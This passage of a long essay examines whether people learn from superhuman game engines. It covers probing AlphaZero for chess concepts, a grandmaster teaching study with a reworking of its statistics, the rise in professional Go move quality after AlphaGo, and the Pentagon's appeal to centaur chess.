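Participants wrote up two games in late 2023, far too few to estimate how often a player would be fooled. A player who picked an adviser at random would have a one-in-nine chance of finding the honest one in both games, so even a perfect record would have been weak evidence. Wins and losses are even less informative, because a weak player may identify the honest adviser too late, or follow good advice and then blunder. A proper trial would need dozens of players and a record, made before every move, of which adviser each player trusted. It would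 also need games with only honest advisers, to show how much good advice players reject once they know someone may be lying.

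## Teaching grandmasters concepts extracted from AlphaZero

In nearly all of those experiments, the researchers had a correct strategy or a table of right answers before they began to teach. A superhuman engine may also contain knowledge that no person has, which someone must find inside the program before anyone can learn it. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere have tried this with AlphaZero, starting by looking in its network for ideas that chess players already had.

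### Familiar ideas in the network

AlphaZero's network processes a position in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so its activations need not correspond to human chess concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether they do.

They calculated the values of familiar concepts, such as king safety or having both bishops, in positions from 100,000 human games. The definitions came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and from 116 functions of their own. For each concept and each layer, they trained a probe to predict the concept's value from the activations alone:

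$$g(z)=w\cdot z+b$$

Here $z$ is the list of activations, $w$ has one weight for each activation and $b$ is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe turns the result into a probability. Training the probe pushes as many weights as possible to zero. If such a simple formula works on new positions, the layer holds the information in an accessible form. The probes generally did much worse on the raw board input and on an untrained network, so AlphaZero's training must have made the information accessible.

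Many human concepts were predictable, though not perfectly. They typically appeared after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The network's relative piece values settled near the textbook ones after about 128,000 steps.

Kramnik, one of the co-authors, had studied games between early versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 evaluated material crudely and the one from step 32,000 evaluated it well. He also thought later versions were better at evaluating king safety and recognizing which attacks would work. The probes gave a similar order, with material first and king safety and mobility later, so they were probably detecting something that affected how AlphaZero played.

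A probe can show that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Probe accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through the network and sometimes fell after that. In the later layers, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict as AlphaZero got stronger. The researchers also used an algorithm to split the activations into recurring patterns without human labels, and most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. They could represent chess knowledge that people lack, or only the steps that turn an evaluation into a move.

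In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a different program, an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their best probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with about 80–85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15. They call the deeper layers "alien", which overstates the evidence, since a failed probe doesn't show what a layer contains.

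They also took probes trained on ordinary chess and tested them on 240 positions from Chess960, where memorised openings don't help. They report a drop of 10–20%, but their table shows drops of 1 to 12 percentage points. The program's versions of these ideas depend only partly on familiar positions.

### Finding a concept vector

McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could learn something new from AlphaZero. Several of them took up the question in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, $M$ stands for the machine's knowledge and $H$ for human knowledge. Schut and colleagues set out to find $M-H$, the knowledge that only the machine has, whereas the earlier probes had been used to study $M\cap H$, the knowledge that both share.

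$M-H$ includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as well as wholly new ideas. This is sensible in chess, where almost any plan uses familiar elements, but it makes the claim easier to support. A plan could count as new even if a grandmaster knew every element of it but had never combined them that way.

The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, called a concept vector. To find one, the researchers take a position and let AlphaZero search. The search tree contains the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it considers inferior. They compare the activations along the two lines, move by move, and look for the vector $v$ that solves

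$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t\le T$$

where $z_t^{+}$ holds the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, $z_t^{-}$ holds those after $t$ moves of the inferior line, and $T$ is the length of the line. The constraints require the preferred line to score at least as high on the concept at every step. The L1 norm, $\lVert v\rVert_1$, is the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries. Minimising it pushes most entries to zero, so the concept depends on relatively few neurons.

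A vector of zeros would satisfy every constraint as literally stated and have the smallest possible norm, so a working version has to require a positive margin. For example, in a layer with two neurons and a margin of 1, the preferred line might be ahead by 1 on the first neuron and by 2 on the second after one move. After two moves, it might be behind by 1 on the first and still ahead by 2 on the second. The solution is $v=(0,\ 0.5)$, which puts the preferred line ahead by exactly 1 both times. It gives no weight to the first neuron, on which the preferred line was ahead only after the first move.

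Some good plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the researchers reverse the inequality, so that the preferred line has less of the concept. They also add constraints by comparing the preferred line with inferior lines that branch off later. They discard pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally.

Even so, one position provides few constraints for a layer with 16,384 neurons. Many vectors will satisfy them, and some will describe only that position. The researchers therefore looked for other positions where the same vector separates the preferred line from an inferior one. They called these positions prototypes and later used them as puzzles for the grandmasters.

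### Filtering for useful and new concepts

To find advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which gives the stronger one an expected score of about 0.61 points per game against the other. Because both versions were late ones, the differences between them reflect what AlphaZero learned late in training.

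The next filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training. The researchers chose the latest checkpoint that picked the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained it to imitate the finished network's move probabilities on some of the concept's prototypes, then tested it on others. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play.

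This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The paper links that figure to the rule for choosing the student, so some concepts may have been removed because no suitable checkpoint existed rather than because a student failed to learn them.

The last filter tested whether a concept was new to people. The researchers ran positions from human grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the two sets:

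$$\text{novelty}_k(v)=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i h_i\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i a_i\Big\rVert^2$$

The directions $h_i$ come from human games and the $a_i$ from AlphaZero's, and $k$ is the number used. $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the coefficients that rebuild $v$ most closely. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild the concept with less error than those from human games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the teaching stage. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching stage and 17 or 18 would pass both.

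This is a rather weak test of novelty. The concept vectors came from lines in AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games should fit them better, even for ideas every grandmaster knows. Nearly three-quarters of the concepts that reached this filter passed it.

### What the layer ranks can show

Schut and colleagues also offer more general evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games do not. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then calculated the rank of the activations in several of AlphaZero's layers. The rank is the number of independent directions in which they vary. If every position's activations lay on a flat sheet through the origin, the rank would be at most 2.

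| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

The researchers searched for concepts in layers 19 and 23, where the activations from AlphaZero's games had a clearly higher rank than those from human games. The difference in layer 19 is 412, or about 5%, so AlphaZero's games produce at least 412 independent directions that the human games do not.

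That result describes two samples of positions, and it doesn't mean that AlphaZero has 412 ideas that people lack. A direction may have nothing to do with good play. AlphaZero's games might also contain a wider variety of positions. Schut and colleagues reply that variety doesn't explain the difference, because the input rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games. But the input rank counts only how many basic features of the board vary independently. Two sets of positions can match on that count and still combine the features differently, and later layers respond to combinations.

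Using the human games to represent $H$ is also a problem, because the activations for both the human and the AlphaZero games come from AlphaZero's network. For a grandmaster's position, they reflect what AlphaZero computes, not what the grandmaster knew. A player may understand a plan but never get the chance to use it, or reach a rich position without understanding it. The ranks were a reasonable guide to which layers to search, but they are weak evidence that machine-only knowledge exists.

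### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle, for example, White has to develop a bishop on move nine. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The position is then the same as the grandmaster's, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

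The change matters several moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn on d4. Black's knight jumps to g4, which exposes the queen to a bishop. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. Black then takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, conventionally worth nine points, for the pawn, a knight and a bishop, which are worth seven together.

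White has no immediate win and keeps developing pieces. White is better with the pawn on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but would be lost if the pawn were on h7.

Schut and colleagues present this as a hint of knowledge that only the machine has, because the plan goes against the usual principles about material. A chess blogger on Lichess disagrees in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. Strong players already know about provoking a weakness and about giving up a queen for smaller pieces. The blogger thinks they often spot the right idea but reject it because they miss a critical move in the variations. So the grandmaster may have known the concepts and chosen e3 only because he or she calculates less well than AlphaZero.

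The objection is strong for this puzzle, since the whole case for g5 seems to depend on the position at the end of the line. But the blogger mentions another reason for the move: a pawn on h6 also makes one of Black's standard pawn advances less effective. A player could learn to use that reason without calculating the sacrifice.

Another puzzle from the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and, five moves later, sacrifices the b-pawn in front of White's king. Schut and colleagues say that in both puzzles a quiet move improves White's pieces and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice, but they admit that it may not be clear exactly what the puzzles share. They also measured how the concept vector relates to known concepts and found links to space and to recapturing pieces, but these links clarify the concept only a little.

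### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

The blog post names the participants as Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held a world championship title of some kind. The published scores are anonymous.

Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles alone. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last phases and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. Each concept had four puzzles per phase. Three of the players studied three concepts and one studied four, and no two players studied the same concept.

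At each stage, the players also summarised their thinking in their own words. The table shows how many puzzles they solved, using AlphaZero's solutions as the answer key.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6% |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | |

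All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept with the queen sacrifice, the grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four.

### Checking the statistics

The last row for a single player is slightly inconsistent. The printed gain is 6 percentage points, but going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a gain of about 9. The printed figure fits 7 of 16, a rise from 37.5% to about 43.8%, so either the 15 is a misprint or the percentage counts a missing answer as a failure. The discrepancy makes almost no difference to the total.

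The paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches the published counts (11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts), but the standard error is too small to fit them.

This can be worked out without the individual results. Two concepts got worse, so they lost at least two puzzles between them, and the eight that improved must have gained at least 13. The changes vary least if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one, three stayed the same and two lost one. The standard deviation is then 1.14, and the standard error is

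$$\frac{1.14}{\sqrt{13}}\approx 0.32$$

Any other set of whole-number changes that fits the counts gives a larger value. The printed 0.12 might be the square of the standard error, since 0.35 squared is about 0.12, but that is only a guess.

The average gain is seven standard errors above zero with the printed figure, which would practically rule out chance, but at most 2.7 with the recalculated one. A t-test then gives a p-value of at least 0.02. If one concept had fallen by two puzzles and another had risen by three, the p-value would be about 0.05. A cruder test that counts only whether each concept went up or down gives 0.11.

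The grandmasters probably improved, since all four changed in the same direction and the pooled gain is large. But the sample is small, so the evidence is far less conclusive than the reported standard error implies.

### What else could explain the improvement

Even if the grandmasters did improve, the cause would be unclear because the study had no control group. Michie's standard would be to compare them with similar players who study the same puzzles without AlphaZero's lines. Part of the gain could come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

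A more specific worry is that studying AlphaZero's solutions primes grandmasters to expect that the answer will often be a quiet or strange-looking move. They could then do better on the next set of positions by distrusting the natural move, without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that top players should be harder to prime than weaker players because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas.

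That is plausible, but it was not tested, and a test would have been fairly easy. Each player studied different concepts, so each could also have tried puzzles from a concept that only another player had studied. If scores had risen just as much on those puzzles, it would have meant that the players had learned about AlphaZero's style in general.

The experiments with student networks did include a comparison of this kind. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved on that concept, but they also improved on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They even improved more than students trained on random positions. The prototypes were evidently good teaching material, but part of what they taught was general, and the same could be true of what grandmasters learned from them.

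Another difficulty is that a move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so a grandmaster who found an equally strong alternative would have failed. AlphaZero's preferences are also partly due to chance in training. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and compared how the networks, without search, would answer the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one of these replies a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%.

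AlphaZero's search would correct some of these preferences, and in many of the puzzles its move may be by far the best. But a higher score shows only that the players agreed with AlphaZero more often. Showing that they played better would require a separate measurement of move quality.

Some of the study's weaknesses could have hidden learning rather than exaggerated it. Schut and colleagues mention that puzzles varied in difficulty and that players overthought their answers. With only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one unusually hard puzzle could cancel out a gain. They gave each player different concepts because they could not tell in advance which ones people could learn. This was reasonable for a first exploration, but only one player tried each concept, so we cannot tell whether a player improved because the concept was easy or because the player learned quickly.

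The players had also solved a quarter of the puzzles before they saw any of AlphaZero's lines, so strong players could find at least some of the ideas without being taught. This weakens the claim that the ideas lie outside human knowledge, though they may still be worth teaching.

Finally, nobody measured whether the players remembered the ideas a month later or used them in a game. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one. The small sample is partly unavoidable because few people play at this level and their time is scarce.

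An experiment outside chess used a control group and a longer follow-up to measure how much people gain from learning from machines and how much of that gain lasts. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (2025) compared populations of learners that began with machine agents to populations that had only human predecessors. The first generation to learn from the machines earned about 405 more reward points per trial than the same generation in the human-only populations. By the last generation, the lead was still 229 points. Performance on the task was much easier to measure than in grandmaster chess, but the same design would work for chess lessons.

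Nobody seems to have repeated the grandmaster study. Outsiders can't rerun the extraction on AlphaZero because its code and games are proprietary. But Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used, so a chess federation or a university could repeat the human part with a control group.

### Recognising, stating and verifying an idea

If the lessons worked, the grandmasters learned to recognise when to play a certain kind of move. They may not have been able to state the idea, and nobody tested whether they could verify it.

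Schut and colleagues had trouble putting the concepts into words. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. They describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that labels like this oversimplify. A player could hardly find the move from the label alone. The grandmasters' comments were more useful but were about particular positions. One explained that the quiet queen move in the other puzzle prevents a knight jump and protects a pawn, and that the queen will be better placed if White later advances the b-pawn.

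Players can use a pattern that they can't put into words, as the students in the Island Game did. Teaching by example takes advantage of this. It also gives people positions already sorted by idea, which Roycroft lacked when he worked from the endgame table. But when a lesson exists only as examples, neither the players nor the researchers can tell whether the idea the players inferred is the one in the concept vector.

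In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) require every explanation to be a statement that a program can test on any board, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". They begin with a good move and a weaker alternative, and let Stockfish play on from both. A statement should be true after the good move and false after the weaker one. It should also be false in near misses, where the player starts with the good move but spoils the advantage a little later.

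The near misses help identify explanations that fit by accident. In one position, the statement "Black has a pawn on d6" was true in the good continuations and false in the bad ones. But it was also true in the near misses, where Black had lost the advantage, so it did little to explain that advantage.

Each statement's score is its lowest accuracy on unseen examples of the three kinds. Eight language models from 2026 averaged between 3% and 17% when asked directly for explanations. Press and Golubev then had each model build a library of general statements, keeping only those true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. A fixed rule chose statements from the library for each move, and the averages rose to between 17% and 30%.

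With only eight examples of each kind, a statement that was true or false at random would average about 35%. Real statements score lower because the positions in a test resemble one another, so a statement is often true in all of them or in none, and either result scores zero. These percentages can rank the methods, but they don't measure how much of an engine's reasoning the statements capture. Press and Golubev don't claim that their statements match that reasoning.

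Fifteen titled players also compared the two kinds of explanation. They preferred those from the libraries in 60% of 232 choices, though the margin of error just includes an even split. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. Nobody tested whether the explanations improved anyone's play. Press and Golubev mention a 2026 study by Cui and colleagues that comes closer, by testing whether people can use written plans from engine lines when the opponent's replies differ from those lines.

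Verifying a move takes more than recognizing a concept or stating it well. A grandmaster can follow the queen sacrifice to the end, because most of Black's replies are captures or direct threats. The player then has to judge a position where White is a queen down with no forced win. AlphaZero evaluates White as better with the pawn on h6 and lost with it on h7. A grandmaster who can see why has usefully checked the move, though this is well short of proving it. A grandmaster who can't see why is still relying on AlphaZero's track record, as they would have without the lesson.

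The study could not distinguish these two players, because every solution was a real AlphaZero move. In the last phase, a player who had learned to expect a surprising quiet move would usually have been right to look for one, but in a game most such moves are bad. A test of verification would therefore include near misses like Press and Golubev's, with positions where a concept's typical move fails for a concrete reason. The grandmaster would see the move and accept or reject it without an engine. Moving Black's pawn from h6 back to h7 would give one such position.

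## Professional Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go offers a much larger but less controlled record of learning from engines than the study of four grandmasters. Its players have trained with superhuman engines for almost ten years but are not allowed to consult one during a game. Databases also hold decades of professional games from before such engines existed. Anything professionals have learned from engines should be visible in the moves they now play on their own.

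### From move 37 to a number for every move

Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, is the best-known engine move that experts first doubted. AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Players had long thought that such a move gave the opponent too much solid territory along the fourth line. One commentator thought at first that it was a mistake, and Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000.

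Experts soon called the move brilliant, but they had not verified this. They had only seen that later stones made good use of it and that AlphaGo won. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, ran the game through KataGo and found that AlphaGo's chances of winning rose most sharply at Lee's move 50. An engine's estimate already factors in the best next move, so playing a good move seldom raises it much. A large jump usually means that the opponent has just made a mistake.

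DeepMind published a paper about AlphaGo but never released the program. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) dates the first public superhuman program to February 2017, when Gian-Carlo Pascutto updated his Go program Leela with methods similar to AlphaGo's. KataGo and others followed. In any position, these programs show several good moves, a win probability for each and the likely continuation.

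Until then, professionals had learned from books, old games and long discussions after their own games, and nobody could reliably measure how good a move was. Shin Jin-seo said in a 2021 interview that the programs had made those discussions almost meaningless. But a professional studying with Leela Zero got answers without reasons, as Roycroft had with his endgame table. Unlike the table's answers, Leela Zero's were very likely to be right but not certain.

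### Move quality since 1950

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, evaluated 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the win rate after that move and after the human's. The quality of a move is then

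$$\text{quality}=100-(W_{\text{engine}}-W_{\text{human}})$$

with both win rates in percent. If KataGo's move wins 55% of the time and the professional's wins 52%, the professional scores 97.

Shin and colleagues adjusted for who was playing and found that the quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, told Scientific American that it was amazing how quickly players had adapted.

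To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50. The score should drift downwards as the database grows, because more sequences are already in it, and it did until it jumped after 2016.

Shin and colleagues suggest that engines encouraged players to try new moves, and that this may have improved their decisions. Their regression gives the following average differences in win rate, in percentage points, from an ordinary move played before superhuman engines.

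| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves improved the most, by 1.11 points, but only reached the quality of other moves. Each game has just one first new move. If that is one move in 60, its extra improvement of about half a point adds less than 0.01 points to the average, which rose by about 0.6. New moves could still have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players then handled better. The regression doesn't test this, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

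### Who improved, and at what stage of the game

Choi and colleagues studied a shorter period in more detail, using the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019, or 749,190 moves in total. (*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft, used 750,990.) By Leela Zero's estimate, the average move before February 2017 gave up 2.47 percentage points of win probability compared with the engine's own choice. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 points smaller, or roughly 30%.

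The study treats the release of Leela as an outside event. Professionals hadn't asked for the program, and its developer, Pascutto, had no interest in playing Go but wanted to learn how deep learning worked. The release is therefore unlikely to have been a response to a change already under way among players. The weakness of this approach is that all professionals got the program at once, so there is no comparison group without it.

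Choi and colleagues therefore compared players who probably used engines more with players who probably used them less. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. In the 2021 draft, Chinese and South Korean players also improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was far lower, judging by internet searches. Both comparisons probably understate the full effect, because older and Japanese players used engines too.

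The improvement was gradual. In the version of their model that allows for trends, it was about 0.15 points in the first full quarter after the release and about 1.3 by the end of 2019. We would expect gradual improvement from learning, but it makes the exact date less informative. An online version of AlphaGo had beaten professionals in 60 straight games around New Year 2017, and anyone could study those games. Better public programs also arrived soon after Leela.

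Most of the gain came early in the game. The extra improvement of younger players was 0.203 points per move over moves 1–30, but only 0.050 over moves 1–180. From these two figures one can work out the average for moves 31–180:

$$\frac{180\times0.050-30\times0.203}{150}\approx0.02$$

After move 30, the young players' extra gain was about a tenth of what it had been before. The 2021 draft's explanation is that a professional who plays 100 practice games with an engine will see much the same opening 100 times, but each later position only once.

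Skill affected players' improvement less than age did. Players in the lowest fifth of the rankings reduced their losses by up to 49%, and those in the top tenth by up to 45%. The weaker players' slightly larger gain is not surprising, since they had more to correct.

### New openings, and fewer of them

Go textbooks teach standard corner sequences, called joseki, which are supposed to give both sides a fair result. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked these sequences through nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. It defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fight.

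For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns made up 8% to 13% of play. After the public programs appeared, the top four's share rose as high as 37%. The most common pattern of the new period had almost never occurred before and soon reached 18.7%. The chance that two games picked at random have the same pattern, calculated by adding up the squares of all the patterns' shares, rose from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 20.

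This is compatible with the rise in novelty because Shin and colleagues compare whole boards, while Choi and colleagues compare single corners. Even if each of the four corners followed one of only ten patterns, there would be 10,000 combinations, without counting the order of the moves, so players can repeat themselves in every corner and still produce a new whole-board position.

The strongest players converged most. In 2021, the ten most common corner patterns made up 67% of those that players in the top tenth started, and 53% for players in the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that engines don't explain their moves, so only a very strong player can make sense of them and know what to play next. That may be right, but top players also have more reason to prepare and more often face opponents who have prepared the same lines. Players now spend less time on the corner patterns and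 more on the later stages, which is consistent with preparing the patterns at home, whether or not they understood them.

Openings can also change quickly without any machine. In the 1930s, Go Seigen and Kitani Minoru led a revolution in opening play in Japan, which a database starting in 1950 doesn't cover. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, uses more than four centuries of professional records, so he can compare the recent change with older ones. According to Cerioli and colleagues' summary of his findings, openings changed very quickly just after AlphaGo and then settled down. This pattern doesn't by itself show that the new openings are better, since fashions also change quickly and then settle.

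### Fights that depend on one another

Cerioli and colleagues measure something other than move quality. They ask how far the separate fights on a board depend on one another, and call this tension. They treat each connected group of stones, and each stretch of disputed empty points, as a node in a network. The link between nodes $i$ and $j$ has the strength

$$w_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\;\Big|\overline{\Delta_i\Delta_j}\Big|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_iE_j}}{19}$$

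Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the nodes, and $L_0$ is a range that shrinks as the board fills. To get $\Delta_i$, a program adds a stone at a random point and records how much KataGo's forecast of who will own the area around node $i$ changes. The bar stands for an average over several such stones. $E_i$ and $E_j$ reflect how exposed a group is or how large a disputed area is.

Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. Two nodes joined by a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1, and so do ten separate such pairs. Three nodes all joined to one another by links of strength 1 have a tension of 2. Tension therefore rises when fights become entangled, not simply when there are more of them.

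In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly stable until 2007 and started to rise after 2008. It peaked in 2016–2019 and has since stayed above its pre-2008 level. It is now only slightly below Leela Zero's.

The rise began so early that it is hard to attribute to engines. Cerioli and colleagues note that its start coincided with the first programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were much weaker than professionals and so probably didn't teach them a new style, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement in move quality after a 2015 release of Crazy Stone. Each four-year period has only about 150 games, from a mixture of tournaments, so part of the early rise may come from changes in who was playing. AlphaGo probably sped up a change that had already begun.

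High tension is not generally a sign of skill. Beginners create more of it than any other human players, because they fight at close quarters all over the board, and tension falls steadily as amateurs improve. Very strong players now leave more connected problems unresolved, which seems to be new.

Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost at least three points of territory by KataGo's estimate. While the result was still open, professionals since 2016 made errors on 4.4% of moves and a mixed group of tournament engines on 2.1%. A first count had given 5% for the professionals and 21% for the engines, which was misleading because engines play on in hopeless positions and give away points when they are safely ahead.

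In those open positions, the professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. Their error rate rose to between 5% and 10% in the middlegame and to nearly 15% around moves 170–190. Fatigue and time pressure may explain part of the increase. The error counts show that complex positions are still hard for people. The paper's title says that AI teaches humans to handle complexity, but the counts don't include professionals from before 2016, so they don't show whether people have improved.

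### Copying and understanding

The rise in the measured quality of play is too large and consistent to be chance. It is less clear what the players learned, partly because they train with engines and their moves are also scored by engines.

If two opening moves are equally good but engines score one of them a point higher, professionals who switch to that move will raise their measured quality by a point without playing any better. Using a second engine helps only a little, since KataGo and Leela Zero both learned by self-play and may share biases. Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge that a neural engine may score players higher when their play resembles its own, and that it can misjudge some groups, as KataGo did with the rings.

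Game results are probably the best evidence that the new moves are stronger, because they don't depend on whoever or whatever judges the moves. Choi and colleagues report that younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015–2016 and 58.5% in 2017–2019. Three years of ageing would also favour the younger group, though. In a more careful model, the rise was 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of it.

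The expert manager's curse of knowledge is a problem here too. A professional who copies a move without knowing the follow-up gets full credit for it and may then go wrong ten or twenty moves later. Choi's main measure stops at move 30 and Shin's at move 60, so they could miss much of the resulting losses. The figures up to move 180 are reassuring, because younger players kept a small advantage in the later moves instead of losing what they had gained.

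Copying a good move does improve a player's game, of course. The question is whether the player could find a similar move in a new position. Shin and colleagues ran several checks to see if memorisation could explain their results:

- They removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total. The quality of the rest still rose after 2016.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left the record, but quality also rose between moves 21 and 50.
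- They looked at replies to moves that KataGo would not have played, where a memorised line should have ended. These improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the database, dated just before the change. The rise in human novelty hardly shrank.

These checks rule out the possibility that players simply recite one long memorized sequence and don't know how to continue when it ends. They are weaker evidence against more realistic forms of memorization, because a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice or another engine's first choice. Choi and colleagues found that young players also came to match Leela Zero's top three and top five suggestions more often.

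A board position can be new as a whole and still contain familiar parts. Four corner patterns of eight moves each take up 32 moves, so a player could still be following memorised patterns well after the full position had stopped matching any recorded game. *The dual edges of AI* makes a related criticism of studies that score single moves, arguing that players' strategic knowledge lies in whole sequences. If so, a fair test of memorisation would have to remove familiar corner sequences as well as matching moves. Players can also use the programs to prepare answers to an opponent's likely mistakes.

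Memorisation would explain another of Choi's results at least as well as understanding would. Quality rose most in games between two young players. The researchers take this as a sign that both had learned from engines. But a memorised opening lasts only as long as both players follow it, so two players who know the same lines will both score very well.

My reading of these numbers is harder to test because none of these studies could observe who had trained with engines or for how long.

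## Whether the results hold outside games

Go professionals train with engines and then play without them, but people who apply results from games to other work usually have in mind a person who keeps working with the machine and can overrule it. The US military took up centaur chess as a model for this in 2015, when engines alone were already as strong as human-engine teams, or nearly so.

### Centaur chess at the Pentagon

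Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, was promoting a "third offset strategy". An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's strengths instead of matching them weapon for weapon. The United States had used battlefield nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s and precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. Work wanted the next advantage over Russia and China to come from people and machines working together, and he repeatedly used freestyle chess as his example.

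Defense News' *Human-Machine Collaboration Could Be Key to Offset Strategy* (2015) reports that he told a London audience in September 2015 that a human and a machine together beat humans alone and machines alone "70 percent of the time". Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015) reports that two months later he called the amateurs' win in the 2005 freestyle tournament a bigger deal than Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. The source of the 70% figure is unclear. In the best head-to-head test, the 2014 Freestyle Battle, centaurs scored 56% against unaided engines, and they had White in more than half of those games.

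Work seems to have got the idea secondhand. In *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*, a news report on another of his speeches, he credits Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over* with the finding that a person and a machine together always beat a machine. Cowen had drawn on Regan's research, which showed only a modest lead for the teams of 2007–08.

Jason Matheny, who directed the US intelligence agencies' research arm, made the same argument for intelligence analysts. Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015) quotes him as saying that a mediocre player with a mediocre chess computer can beat any grandmaster and any top computer. The 2005 amateurs were weak players, but they used Shredder and Fritz, which were among the best engines on the market. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and defence analyst, is the person most associated with the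 term "centaur warfighting". He went further in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), predicting that because hybrid teams were the best in chess, they would also be the best in combat.

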